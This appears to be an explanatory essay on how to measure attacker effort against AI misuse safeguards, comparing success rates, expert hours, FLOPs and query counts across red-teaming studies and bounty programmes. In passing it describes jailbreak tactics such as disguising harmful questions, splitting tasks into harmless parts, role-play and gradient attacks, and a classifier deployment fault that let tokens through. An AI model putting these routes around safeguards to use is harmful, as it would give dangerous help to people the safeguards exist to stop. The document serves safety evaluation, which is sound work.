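# Why AI misuse safeguards have no common unit of attacker effort

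## What a unit of attacker effort would have to measure

Misuse safeguards are measures a developer adds to an AI model to stop users from getting harmful help from it, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), monitor conversations and ban accounts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop users who already have access from getting the model to behave harmfully, access safeguards keep dangerous users from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time.

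A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or hacking, which makes it far more useful to someone whose project raises dozens of questions. Testers decide what share of requests counts as "most". FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, set the threshold at more than three quarters in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

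Developers and outside testers use red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat safeguards in order to measure or improve them. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which an attack works. These two shares can differ a lot. If a red team tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and gets through once on each, its success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests.

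Testers would like to report how hard a model's safeguards are to get past, but they have no standard measure of this. Some count hours of expert work, while others count queries to the model, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), computing power or dollars.

### Why the success rate is not enough

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models receive the same request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other complies on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries gives both models a success rate of 100%, although the attacker worked ten times as hard on the second.

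*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes the standard formula for the same reason: it counts a success as one whether it took a single query or the entire budget. The paper proposes discounting each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. This distinguishes the two models in the example, but it also combines how often an attack works and how many steps it takes into one score. An attack that works rarely but quickly can therefore score the same as one that works often but slowly. There is also no reason, based on how attackers behave, to use a square rather than some other curve.

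A cleaner fix is to divide the attacker's average budget per request by the success rate, as *TRACE* (2026) does, to get the expected effort per successful jailbreak. An attack that averages eight queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests takes an average of 20 queries per success. This figure is easy to interpret, but it is only as good as the unit used for the budget, and *TRACE* leaves that open by using each test protocol's "native effort unit". One protocol therefore gives a result in queries and another in something else, and the formula provides no way to compare them.

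### Work factor, and effort in place of time

Security engineers have long wanted a number of this kind. They call it the work factor, meaning the effort an adversary needs to break a system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the textbook example. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. An attacker who types one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days, working nonstop, to try them all. An attacker with a machine that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. The number of possible passwords is the same in both cases, but whether it is large enough depends on the attacker, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to compare the work factor with a potential attacker's resources.

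A unit of attacker effort works best in cryptography. A designer knows how many keys a cipher has, and each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work of trying them all, although this calculation holds only until someone finds a faster method. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many other protections do not allow the calculation, because there is no systematic attack on them whose steps could be counted. Attackers get in by indirect routes, such as searching for an error in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long such a search will take. Jailbreaking looks much more like searching for an error than trying every key. Nobody knows how many prompts are worth trying against a given model, or how many of them would work.

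A rougher precedent comes from physical security, where testers rate safes by the time a burglar needs to break in. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) recounts how the researchers Leversage and Byres adapted this measure to computer networks as a mean time to compromise, estimated separately for each level of adversary.

The most careful treatment of the problem is *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993). It starts from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure of how a system behaves under attack, whereas the official ratings of the day described how carefully its makers had built it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead of time, because a system that nobody attacks can go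 unbreached forever, however weak it is.

The mathematics then carries over almost unchanged. Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. E is uncertain, so it has a probability distribution, and the security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

gives the chance that the system is still unbreached after an attacker has spent effort e. If R(100 hours) is 0.8, then one attack in five succeeds within a hundred hours. From the same curve one can read the mean effort to breach, or the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next small unit of effort succeeds given that everything before it has failed. A single figure such as "40 hours to jailbreak" is one draw from this distribution, or at best its average.

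Littlewood and colleagues meant the effort variable, e, to cover financial cost, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability, including anything learned offline or on another system. They also wanted it to include bribes, which are paid in an instant and succeed or fail depending on their size. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, a later work in the same line, adds education, processor time, time online and working hours. Neither work gives a formula for combining these into one number, although the theory needs a single effort variable and assumes that one can be found.

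Littlewood and colleagues were candid about this and called their work tentative. Several of the difficulties they listed have come back with jailbreaks.

A sensible attacker tries the most promising idea first, so her chance of success per hour (the hazard rate) should fall as the good ideas run out. She also learns from failure, which should raise it. In 1993 nobody knew whether these two effects cancelled, which would make the hazard rate constant and the mathematics simple.

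A unit of attacker effort would also have to account for how the efforts of different attackers add up. If attackers are all alike, act independently and succeed at random, only their total effort matters, and ten thousand people who spend an hour each are equivalent to one team that spends ten thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable, since attackers talk to each other and draw on the same ideas. The question matters in practice for a chatbot with a public following of hobbyist jailbreakers.

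They also saw that some weaknesses, once found, allow many more breaches with little effort, so their distribution covers only the first breach through each weakness. Applied to jailbreaks, it covers the effort of finding one but not of reusing it.

Breaches and failed attempts also differ in value to the attacker. Someone who has ruled out nine tenths of the possible passwords has not got in, but she could sell what she has learned. A count that starts from zero for each new attacker leaves out the value of that information.

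Littlewood and colleagues hoped to settle some of these questions through experiments with "tame" attackers, a description that also fits red-teaming. In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran two such experiments to study how to measure effort and reward. But Verendel's survey of pre-2008 research on quantifying security concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis", according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*.

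Researchers in the 1990s were short of data, because few people would break into a system repeatedly under observation. FAR.AI, by contrast, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models for its leaderboard. But Littlewood and colleagues also advised starting with systems of modest security, because only those yield enough breaches to study. This is still a problem for AI models, because the ones whose strength matters most hardly ever break in a test.

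### Five tests for a common unit

These precedents suggest that a common unit for jailbreaks should add up across the parts of an attack and stay stable from one attacker to another. It should also allow comparisons across systems and types of attack, give the same result when someone repeats the measurement, and be relevant to a decision.

A unit of attacker effort would have to combine different kinds of work into one total, which is hard to do. Suppose an attacker reads forums for two days, buys a few accounts, runs 5,000 automated prompts overnight and spends an afternoon checking which answers are any good. Counting hours of work leaves out the overnight run, while counting queries leaves out the two days of reading. A dollar figure can cover everything, but only if someone assigns a wage to the attacker's time. Ehghaghi and colleagues get a single total by counting floating-point operations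 (FLOPs, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) for the target model, any second model that writes the attacks, and the model that judges the answers. This count leaves out the work of a person who thinks up the attack. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of models that carry out multi-step tasks, limits both the number of strategies an attacker can try and the number of conversation turns per strategy. It keeps these limits separate because there is no way to convert one into the other.

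A unit of effort probably can't give the same figure for every attacker. Littlewood and colleagues argued that a security figure always describes a system together with the threats around it, just as a reliability figure describes a machine in a given use. FAR.AI found that, for some models, real expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. It might be enough for the ranking of systems to stay the same across attackers, even if the figures change. If model A takes more effort to break than model B for both a novice and an expert, a buyer can choose between them without knowing who will attack. Testers can check whether rankings hold in this way, and a unit whose rankings don't hold is of little use for comparing systems.

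Comparison also fails when testers run each attack with its original search settings. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations do this, so sharing datasets and judges does not equalise resources. An attack that uses more resources then looks like a better attack. The paper proposes a common limit on calls to the target model, which is fair between attacks that mainly use calls but less fair for attacks that rely more on other resources.

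Dividing one measurement of attacker effort by another doesn't remove the dependence on the unit. *TRACE* divides the effort needed to jailbreak a defended model by the effort needed to jailbreak the same model without the defence. The unit cancels, which makes the dependence harder to see, but ratios from tests that use different units still shouldn't be compared. For example, a defence that forces attackers to write prompts twice as long can double the number of tokens they need without changing the number of queries. The same defence then has a ratio of 2 in a test that counts tokens and 1 in a test that counts queries.

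FLOPs are arguably the most repeatable unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that running time can vary by orders of magnitude with the hardware and the way the software batches its work, while the number of operations stays the same. Dollar figures are less stable because they depend on pricing. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calculates the cost of a query from its token usage and the developer's price, so a price cut would make a model look easier to break even if its safeguards hadn't changed. Human hours are hard to remeasure because someone who has already found a jailbreak can't discover it afresh.

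Finally, the unit would have to help someone decide whether to release a model. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to compare what an attack requires with the attacker's resources, and Littlewood and colleagues mention the related practice of comparing the cost of breaking a cipher with the value of the data it protects. Someone deciding on a release has to imagine a particular attacker (a lone graduate student, a criminal group, a state) and judge whether the measured effort would stop them. Hours and dollars are well suited to this, but few people can judge whether 500 trillion operations would deter a terrorist. Ehghaghi and colleagues respond that FLOPs can be converted into energy, processor time and dollars, which is true for the computing part of an attack.

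A candidate unit that does well on one of these tests tends to do worse on another. For example, FLOPs are easy to reproduce largely because they leave out the human attacker, even though the decision is about that attacker. This does not prove that a common unit is impossible.

### When the search finds nothing

All of this assumes that the red team eventually succeeds, which it may not against the best-defended models. The testers can then report only a lower bound, which is that a jailbreak, if one exists, costs more than they spent, by an unknown amount. FAR.AI reports such a bound for the two strongest models on its leaderboard, putting the cost of finding a universal jailbreak "in this way" at more than $14,000. The bound applies only to the attacks and testers FAR.AI used. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and an attacker with a better idea might have found a jailbreak for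 much less.

The bound is also weaker than it looks. If a red team works for 300 hours with a constant hazard rate of λ per hour, the simplest of the 1993 assumptions, its chance of finding nothing is exp(−300λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.01, so a team that finds nothing can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that the mean effort to breach is at least about 100 hours, a third of the time it worked. Even that does not follow if the hazard rate is not constant, because a team that was still learning when it stopped may have been close to a breakthrough.

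Littlewood and colleagues also raised the possibility that R(e) never reaches zero, meaning that some systems would withstand unlimited effort. After a failed search, testers cannot tell whether they have found such a system or one that would have failed with a little more effort.

Formulas can give misleading results in these cases. The *TRACE* formula divides by the success rate, so it has no value when there are no successes. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate, and write infinity when an attack does not reach that rate within ten queries. For one version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, they record infinity for an attack that uses the model's internal gradients, although that attack succeeded on 31% of requests. An attack that used ready-made templates and little computation reached 50% on the same model with about 52 trillion operations.

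Lower bounds do not rank systems, either. If one laboratory reports more than 1,000 hours and another more than 100, the first may have stronger safeguards, or it may have run a longer test. Medical trials have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. Statisticians handle it with survival analysis, which records each of those patients as having lived at least that long. *Helpful to a Fault* applies survival analysis to attacks on models and plots how many have succeeded by each point in the budget. This method uses data from failed attacks as well as successful ones, but it needs a fair number of successes to estimate the typical effort.

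### Who reports in which unit

FAR.AI says that developers have until now described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the version before it. FAR.AI was launching its own measure at the time, so it had a reason to stress the lack of a common standard. Still, comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't give outsiders a unit they could apply to another company's model.

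Independent testers have not settled on a common unit either. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave success rates and described the attackers as low-skill. In July, FAR.AI switched to a measure in dollars. Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. UK AISI wanted its principles to drive standardisation, but its summary of them prescribes no unit. It asks developers to say which attackers they have in mind and what evidence they hold.

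| Document | What the result counts | Kind of effort |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI) | Dollars to find a universal jailbreak | Money |
| *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI) | Success rate, with the attacker's skill in words | None |
| *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan) | Chance of a break within one attempt | None |
| *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (UK AISI) | No unit prescribed in the summary | None |
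| *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | FLOPs to reach a set success rate | Computing work |
| *Fair ASR* | Success rate under a shared limit on calls | Calls to the target model |
| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* | Success rate, discounted for extra steps | Attack steps |
| *TRACE* | Cost per successful jailbreak | Whatever the protocol counts |
| *Helpful to a Fault* | Chance of success within a budget | Strategies, and turns per strategy |

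A success rate converts easily into dollars only if the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. In that case, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt needs 20 attempts on average, and multiplying by the price per attempt gives the expected cost. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer than 20. An attacker whose account the developer bans after the fifth attempt may never reach the twentieth, or may also have to pay for new accounts.

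## Hours of human work, and how they depend on skill

Hours of human work are the easiest unit of attacker effort to picture. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) uses them to compare two leading AI systems released six months apart. For each model, the institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer questions about biological misuse. Finding one took about 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, which the institute reports as a 40-fold increase.

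The two jobs were different, though. On the earlier model, the expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. On the later one, the team had to invent a new and complex attack, which took seven hours. These times don't show how much harder it became to discover an attack, because the time the team would have needed on the earlier model without a public attack is unknown. The old attack also worked slightly better, on 98% of requests compared with 89% for the new one.

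The comparison is reasonable in that real attackers use the easiest method that works, which took 10 minutes for one model and seven hours for the other when each was tested. But these times depend on what other people have published. If someone posted the new attack online, the time for the second model could fall from seven hours to 10 minutes, with no change to its safeguards.

People who repeat the number tend to leave out these conditions. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak "increased from minutes to several hours across multiple model generations", but doesn't mention that one of the attacks was already public. The testers are more careful. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working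 on better ones.

### Starting and stopping the clock

A figure in hours depends on who attacks, what they already know, what access they have, when the clock starts and what stops it. Davies's team had been attacking frontier models for two years, and the seven hours don't include that practice. Seven hours is a fair measure of what a practised attacker needs, but if a team that had never jailbroken anything had taken the same time, it would mean the model had much weaker safeguards.

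Anthropic documented these choices in unusual detail when it tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier screens the user's prompt and another screens the answer as the model produces it. A language model writes their training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten set questions.

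About 800 people applied. Anthropic had a language model score most of them on effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people in all, from newcomers to full-time bug hunters. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. Anthropic told them how the system was built, and for most of the programme it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. The test treated being blocked three times as a sign of genuine red-teaming when counting active participants. On a live service, that many blocks might get an attacker's account banned, so the test hours probably include little or no time spent replacing banned accounts.

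Sharma and colleagues estimated participants' working time from usage logs rather than timing them directly. They divided the logs into equal intervals and counted a participant as working in every interval in which she sent at least one query. The estimate depends heavily on the interval length. Someone who sends a query every 20 minutes for three hours would be counted as working for 45 minutes with five-minute intervals, but for three hours with thirty-minute intervals.

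The researchers surveyed 69 participants about their hours and chose the interval length that best matched the answers. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" matches the bottom of that range. Even this may be too high, because the estimate relies on self-reported hours, which participants may have overstated.

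The survey can correct the total, but not how much each kind of work contributes to it. In the logs, a script that runs overnight appears as eight hours of effort, and an afternoon spent thinking about the problem away from the keyboard doesn't appear at all.

The definition of success matters just as much, because it determines when to stop counting hours. Sharma and colleagues scored each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical unguarded answer, and a universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. None of the 113 submitted reports did so, but nine passed on at least seven. If Anthropic had required only seven, the same 4,720 hours would have produced nine successes, or about one per 520 hours. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unguarded answer,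 no report passed on more than five questions.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal when Anthropic announced the result. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. He has a point, particularly for an attacker who needs help with only two or three steps. Anthropic chose the strict goal because it thought a novice would need reliable answers to nearly every question in a long project.

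Participants also targeted the scoring criteria. Many of the best-scoring reports relied on very long answers that happened to cover many of the listed points, and Sharma and colleagues think much of this text would have been of little use to an attacker. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a fault that let up to 128 tokens through after a classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers did not count it because the fault was in how they had deployed the classifiers, not in the classifiers themselves. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the fault too.

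### One team's time, a crowd's time and time without success

Published hour figures measure different things. The institute's seven hours is the time one team took to succeed. Anthropic's 4,720 hours is the combined time of 183 people, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, so it is only a lower bound on the time needed to find one.

Active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. Treating their total hours as one long attack assumes that separate efforts add up, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted in 1993. One person working for 500 hours may find something that 20 people working for 25 hours each would all miss, and the reverse can also happen.

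Anthropic followed the private test with a public challenge in February 2025. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. It held for five days. Four participants eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic classed as universal. The five days are yet another measure of time, since calendar time depends on how many people are attacking at once. The result is also hard to compare with the private test, because Anthropic had since reworked the prototype to refuse far fewer harmless queries. Anthropic said the new version was about as robust, but the system may have been weaker, or the public attackers may have been better.

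*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounty programmes that tested four versions of the classifiers, each with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The oldest version had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, as the prototype did. The next used an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The third added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. In the production version, the first stage is a simple probe of the model's internal activity.

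| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Discovery time, as reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 0.0187 | 27 hours (average for four universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0089 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage | 5 | 0.0088 | 33 hours (average for all high-risk vulnerabilities) |
| Production | 1 | 0.0051 | 30 hours (the only one found) |

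Each version is at least as strong as the one before it when measured by vulnerabilities per thousand queries, and the production version is almost four times as strong as the oldest. But the production version's discovery time is only slightly better than the oldest version's and much worse than the exchange classifier's.

However, the discovery times can't be compared fairly, because they average different things and two of them are based on a single attack. They also come only from people who succeeded. Leaving out someone who gave up after 60 hours, for example, makes discovery look quicker than it is.

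Accurate figures for the effort spent attacking the production version can differ widely. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported taking 30 hours, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking that version. Anthropic could truthfully give either number as the time a serious break took. It could also say that 1,736 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

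Even the two pooled totals, 4,720 and 1,736 hours, don't measure quite the same thing. For the newer one, Cunningham and colleagues used the same log method but with five-minute intervals. Those 1,736 hours contained about 198,000 attempts, or nearly two a minute. Most people can't write a prompt and read the answer that fast, so software probably did a good part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues make the rate per query their main measure because they expect the other figures to depend more on how much testing each version received. But the rate is imprecise when breaks are this rare. The production version is probably stronger than the oldest one, but the test doesn't prove it. If it had been no stronger, and each query had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 queries would still have turned up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time.

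A long search that finds no jailbreak in one system may be weak evidence about the next. The oldest version in the table had the same two-classifier design as the 2025 prototype, which nobody had broken in 4,720 hours, yet participants found four universal jailbreaks in it, after 27 hours each on average by their own account. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tuned the later system to refuse about 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. Much of the prototype's strength may have come from refusing nearly anything that looked suspicious.

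### What an expert adds

One group's failure to break a safeguard is weak evidence that a more skilled group would fail. Participants in the bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version and found no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many hours this took.

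FAR.AI measured the effect of skill more directly in the tests behind its *AI Security Leaderboard*. It collected 67 known jailbreaking components, such as ways of framing a request or disguising its wording. A program drew 1,000 combinations of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 using their sense of what usually works.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
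| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) |
| Expert's advantage per combination | about 12 times | about 26 times |

The expert's pool of combinations was half the size of the random pool, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok 4.5, a random searcher would need to test about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak, while the expert would need one or two. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random searcher would need about 56 and the expert about two. If every combination takes the same time to test, an hour of the expert's work is equivalent to 12 hours of random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

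Gemini is harder to break than Grok by both methods, but it is about 3.5 times as hard with random combinations and only about 1.7 times as hard with the expert's. How much longer one model takes to break than another therefore depends partly on the attacker, and no single correction for skill would fix this, because the correction differs from model to model.

FAR.AI compared how often attacks succeeded across ten combinations of model and domain (the two models in five domains each). The expert and the random search ranked these combinations in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. FAR.AI concludes that the expert made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already exposed, and did not find new ones.

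This supports using effort figures only for ranking, but the evidence is narrow. It comes from one expert and two weak models, and the expert had to use the same components as the program and spread the combinations evenly over the main types of attack. Someone free to invent an attack, or to adapt it to a model's responses, might find other weak spots. Neither method found a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't show which of the two is stronger, or whether a novice and an expert would rank them the same way.

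### Skill at jailbreaking and knowledge of the subject

Everything so far concerns skill at jailbreaking. An attacker who wants to build a chemical or biological weapon also needs to understand the science, which is a separate skill. A skilled jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the model's answer is correct, and a trained chemist may never have tried to jailbreak a model.

The tests mostly measure skill at jailbreaking, and the testers supply the ability to judge the answers. Anthropic asked applicants about their experience with jailbreaking, and participants then learned from its grading system which of their answers were detailed enough. Outside the test, a jailbreaker with no training in chemistry would have to work this out for herself. She might spend days checking an answer, or stop too early with a wrong one. In explaining why universal jailbreaks worry them, Sharma and colleagues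 similarly say that people who can't verify scientific claims need a reliable source.

FAR.AI also separated the two abilities. It hired specialists to review half of its test questions, but its own red-teamers, who were not specialists, judged a sample of the answers to check its automatic graders. They counted an answer as a success if it was specific enough for a specialist to assess, whether or not it was right. This is a defensible measure of whether the safeguards held, but the recorded time may end before the attacker has anything that works.

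Knowledge of the subject can also make jailbreaking easier. One of the two main strategies in the strongest reports that Anthropic received was to reword a harmful question so that it looked innocent. Other jailbreakers split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Both methods are easier for someone who knows which details matter and which can be left out of the prompt, and a specialist also needs less information from the model. The hours recorded by skilled jailbreakers may therefore be too low for a novice, who would struggle to get an answer and to judge it, and too high for a chemist who is missing only two steps and has a good idea of how to ask about them. These studies did not time novices or chemists like this.

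### When the attacker is a language model

A person's skill is hard to vary in a controlled way, but one language model is easy to swap for another. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human red-teamers. They removed the refusal training from 22 openly available models so that these would carry out attacks, and tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers used four published methods modelled on human tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

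Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were harder to break. What mattered most for a given target was the gap between the two. The researchers express each score p as

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap δ is the attacker's value minus the target's, and the success rate then follows a simple line:

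logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

For the typical target in the study, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79. An attacker that scores the same as its target has a gap of zero and so succeeds on about 31% of requests. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Against a target that scored 85%, the formula gives it a success rate of 5%. If the scores were swapped, the rate would be about 80%. The same 25 tries therefore produce far more success for one attacker than for another, so counting tries has the same problem as counting hours.

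The line does not fit every model. Four early versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models, were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the typical line. They attribute the difference to unusually heavy safety training. Developers can evidently make a model harder to break than the line predicts by working on its defences.

The study also found that an attacker's success rate correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. This is only a correlation, and strong models tend to do well in every subject, but it fits the idea that breaking safeguards and knowing how to make a weapon are different skills.

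Panfilov and colleagues also forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They treat a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%, which those models will exceed. By their formula, such an attacker would succeed on only about 11% of requests against a model that scored 95%. If they are right, attacks will take more hours of human work as models become more capable, even if developers add no new safeguards.

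Evidence from human attackers so far suggests that a model's capability is only weakly related to how well it resists attacks. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to human-written attacks from a public competition. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into them.

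One likely reason for the disagreement is that people attack differently from these language models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their four methods don't cover everything a person might try, and that people carry what they learn from one request to the next. A single exam score is also a crude measure of a person's ability to deceive a machine. The capability gap seems to predict well what a language model can do with a fixed recipe, but it hasn't yet been shown to do the same for people.

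The study still raises the question of what an hour of human work means once AI systems do the attacking. A person might spend an hour setting up a program that then attacks a model for a week. If testers count only the person's time, the figure falls as the tools improve, until it measures little more than how long it takes to start the program. If they also count the program's running time, they are adding human hours to machine hours, which have almost nothing in common. The footnote about experts with automated tools suggests that some of the strongest attacks already combine human and machine work.

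Testers could instead measure difficulty by the hours a human expert would need without such help. The institute already does this for hacking tasks. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, then finds the task length at which AI models succeed half the time. That length had risen to more than an hour by mid-2025. A "seven-hour" safeguard would then be one that takes an expert seven hours to break by hand, regardless of who or what attacks it in practice. But someone would have to keep breaking models by hand to calibrate the scale. Jailbreaks are also hard to rate this way because nobody knows beforehand whether there is one to find.

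Old figures also go out of date as attackers improve. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The institute's seven hours came from a team with more experience than the one that had needed 10 minutes, so the figure may understate how much the safeguards had improved. It may also overstate how long the same model would last against the same team today. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the release of a much stronger open model is a reason to retest systems already in use. Prices and query counts would go out of date for the same reason, but a figure in hours looks more permanent than it is because the unit is fixed.

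### The case for expert time

Still, testers have good reasons to keep recording hours. People who have never seen a jailbreak can compare seven hours with the free time of a hobbyist or the payroll of a criminal group. Hours can also include the reading and planning that a count of queries leaves out, if testers record their work as they go.

The best argument for using expert time is that it can serve as a conservative estimate for everyone else. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. If experts are faster than novices, a developer who plans for the expert's time will not overestimate how long safeguards would delay a novice. Nobody then has to time novices, who are hard to recruit for this and stop being novices once they have practised. This also makes expert hours appealing to developers who have to argue that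 a model is safe enough to release.

The argument holds only if the novice has to discover the jailbreak herself. The institute's 10-minute attack was already public, and following a published attack takes much less skill than inventing one, so a novice might have needed little more time than the expert. The experts in the test must also be at least as good as the attackers the developer is worried about. The bounty programme for the two-stage classifiers did not meet this condition, since people outside it found what its participants had missed.

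Even where the argument holds, it gives only a minimum for the time a novice would need. The institute doesn't say how much longer a novice would take than an expert, and FAR.AI's factors of 12 and 26 can't supply that figure, because they compare an expert with a program that picks at random from components FAR.AI had already collected and adapted. A real novice would start without those components, but would probably choose better than at random and could ask another AI model for help.

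## Queries, tokens and computing power

When software carries out the attack, testers can count its actions instead of estimating how long people worked. The easiest unit to count is the query, which is one prompt to a model and the model's answer. Software can log every query, so two testers reading the same log should get the same total.

Query counts are comparable only if they include queries to the same kinds of models. Besides the target, many automated attacks use an attacker model to write the prompts and a judge model to decide whether each answer counts as a success. In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) count calls to the target and the attacker model but not to the judge. Counted this way, their own attack takes an average of 7.9 calls per successful jailbreak, fewer than any of the six older attacks they compared it with. In an appendix, they estimate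 that including judge calls would raise the average to about 41 with one judge and about 104 with the panel of three judges they used.

The ranking of attacks may still hold even though the 7.9 leaves out the judge, because Kulshreshtha and colleagues say that earlier papers left it out too. But comparing 7.9 with a total that included everything would be badly misleading. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about what the 7.9 includes. According to the main text, it includes calls to a small model that repairs badly formatted answers, but according to the appendix, it covers only calls to the target.

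The judge's calls belong in the total if the attack uses the verdicts to choose its next prompt or to decide when to stop. An attacker without a judge model would have to read the answers and make those judgments herself. If the testers added the judge only to score the results, its calls don't belong in the total, because a real attacker would never make them.

Averages per successful jailbreak can also leave out the failures. In the same paper, an older attack succeeded on only 3.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 49.2% on GPT-5.1. Its average queries per success still make Opus look like the easier target, at 28.4 compared with 52.7 for GPT-5.1. The 28.4 can't include the queries spent on failed requests, because the attack would then have averaged only about one query per request, and it works by trying repeatedly. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will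 succeed has to spend queries on all of them. Dividing the average budget by the success rate, as *TRACE* does, would count the failures.

One query can also take far more work than another. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed three attacks up to ten queries per request. A template attack puts the request into ready-made wording, and a model-refined attack uses an attacker model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. Both send up to ten prompts. A gradient attack uses the target's internal calculations to find changes that make the target more likely to comply. It tests 128 candidate changes at each step, so its ten queries can involve 1,280 tests.

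### Easy requests and hard ones

Even with a fixed counting rule, a single figure has to summarise requests of very different difficulty. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025, since revised), Xiu, Yang and colleagues ran a gradient attack on 40 openly available models, using 100 harmful requests and no limit on the number of rounds. The attack eventually succeeded on every request to every model. The median was below ten rounds on 31 models, but one request to one model took 926 rounds.

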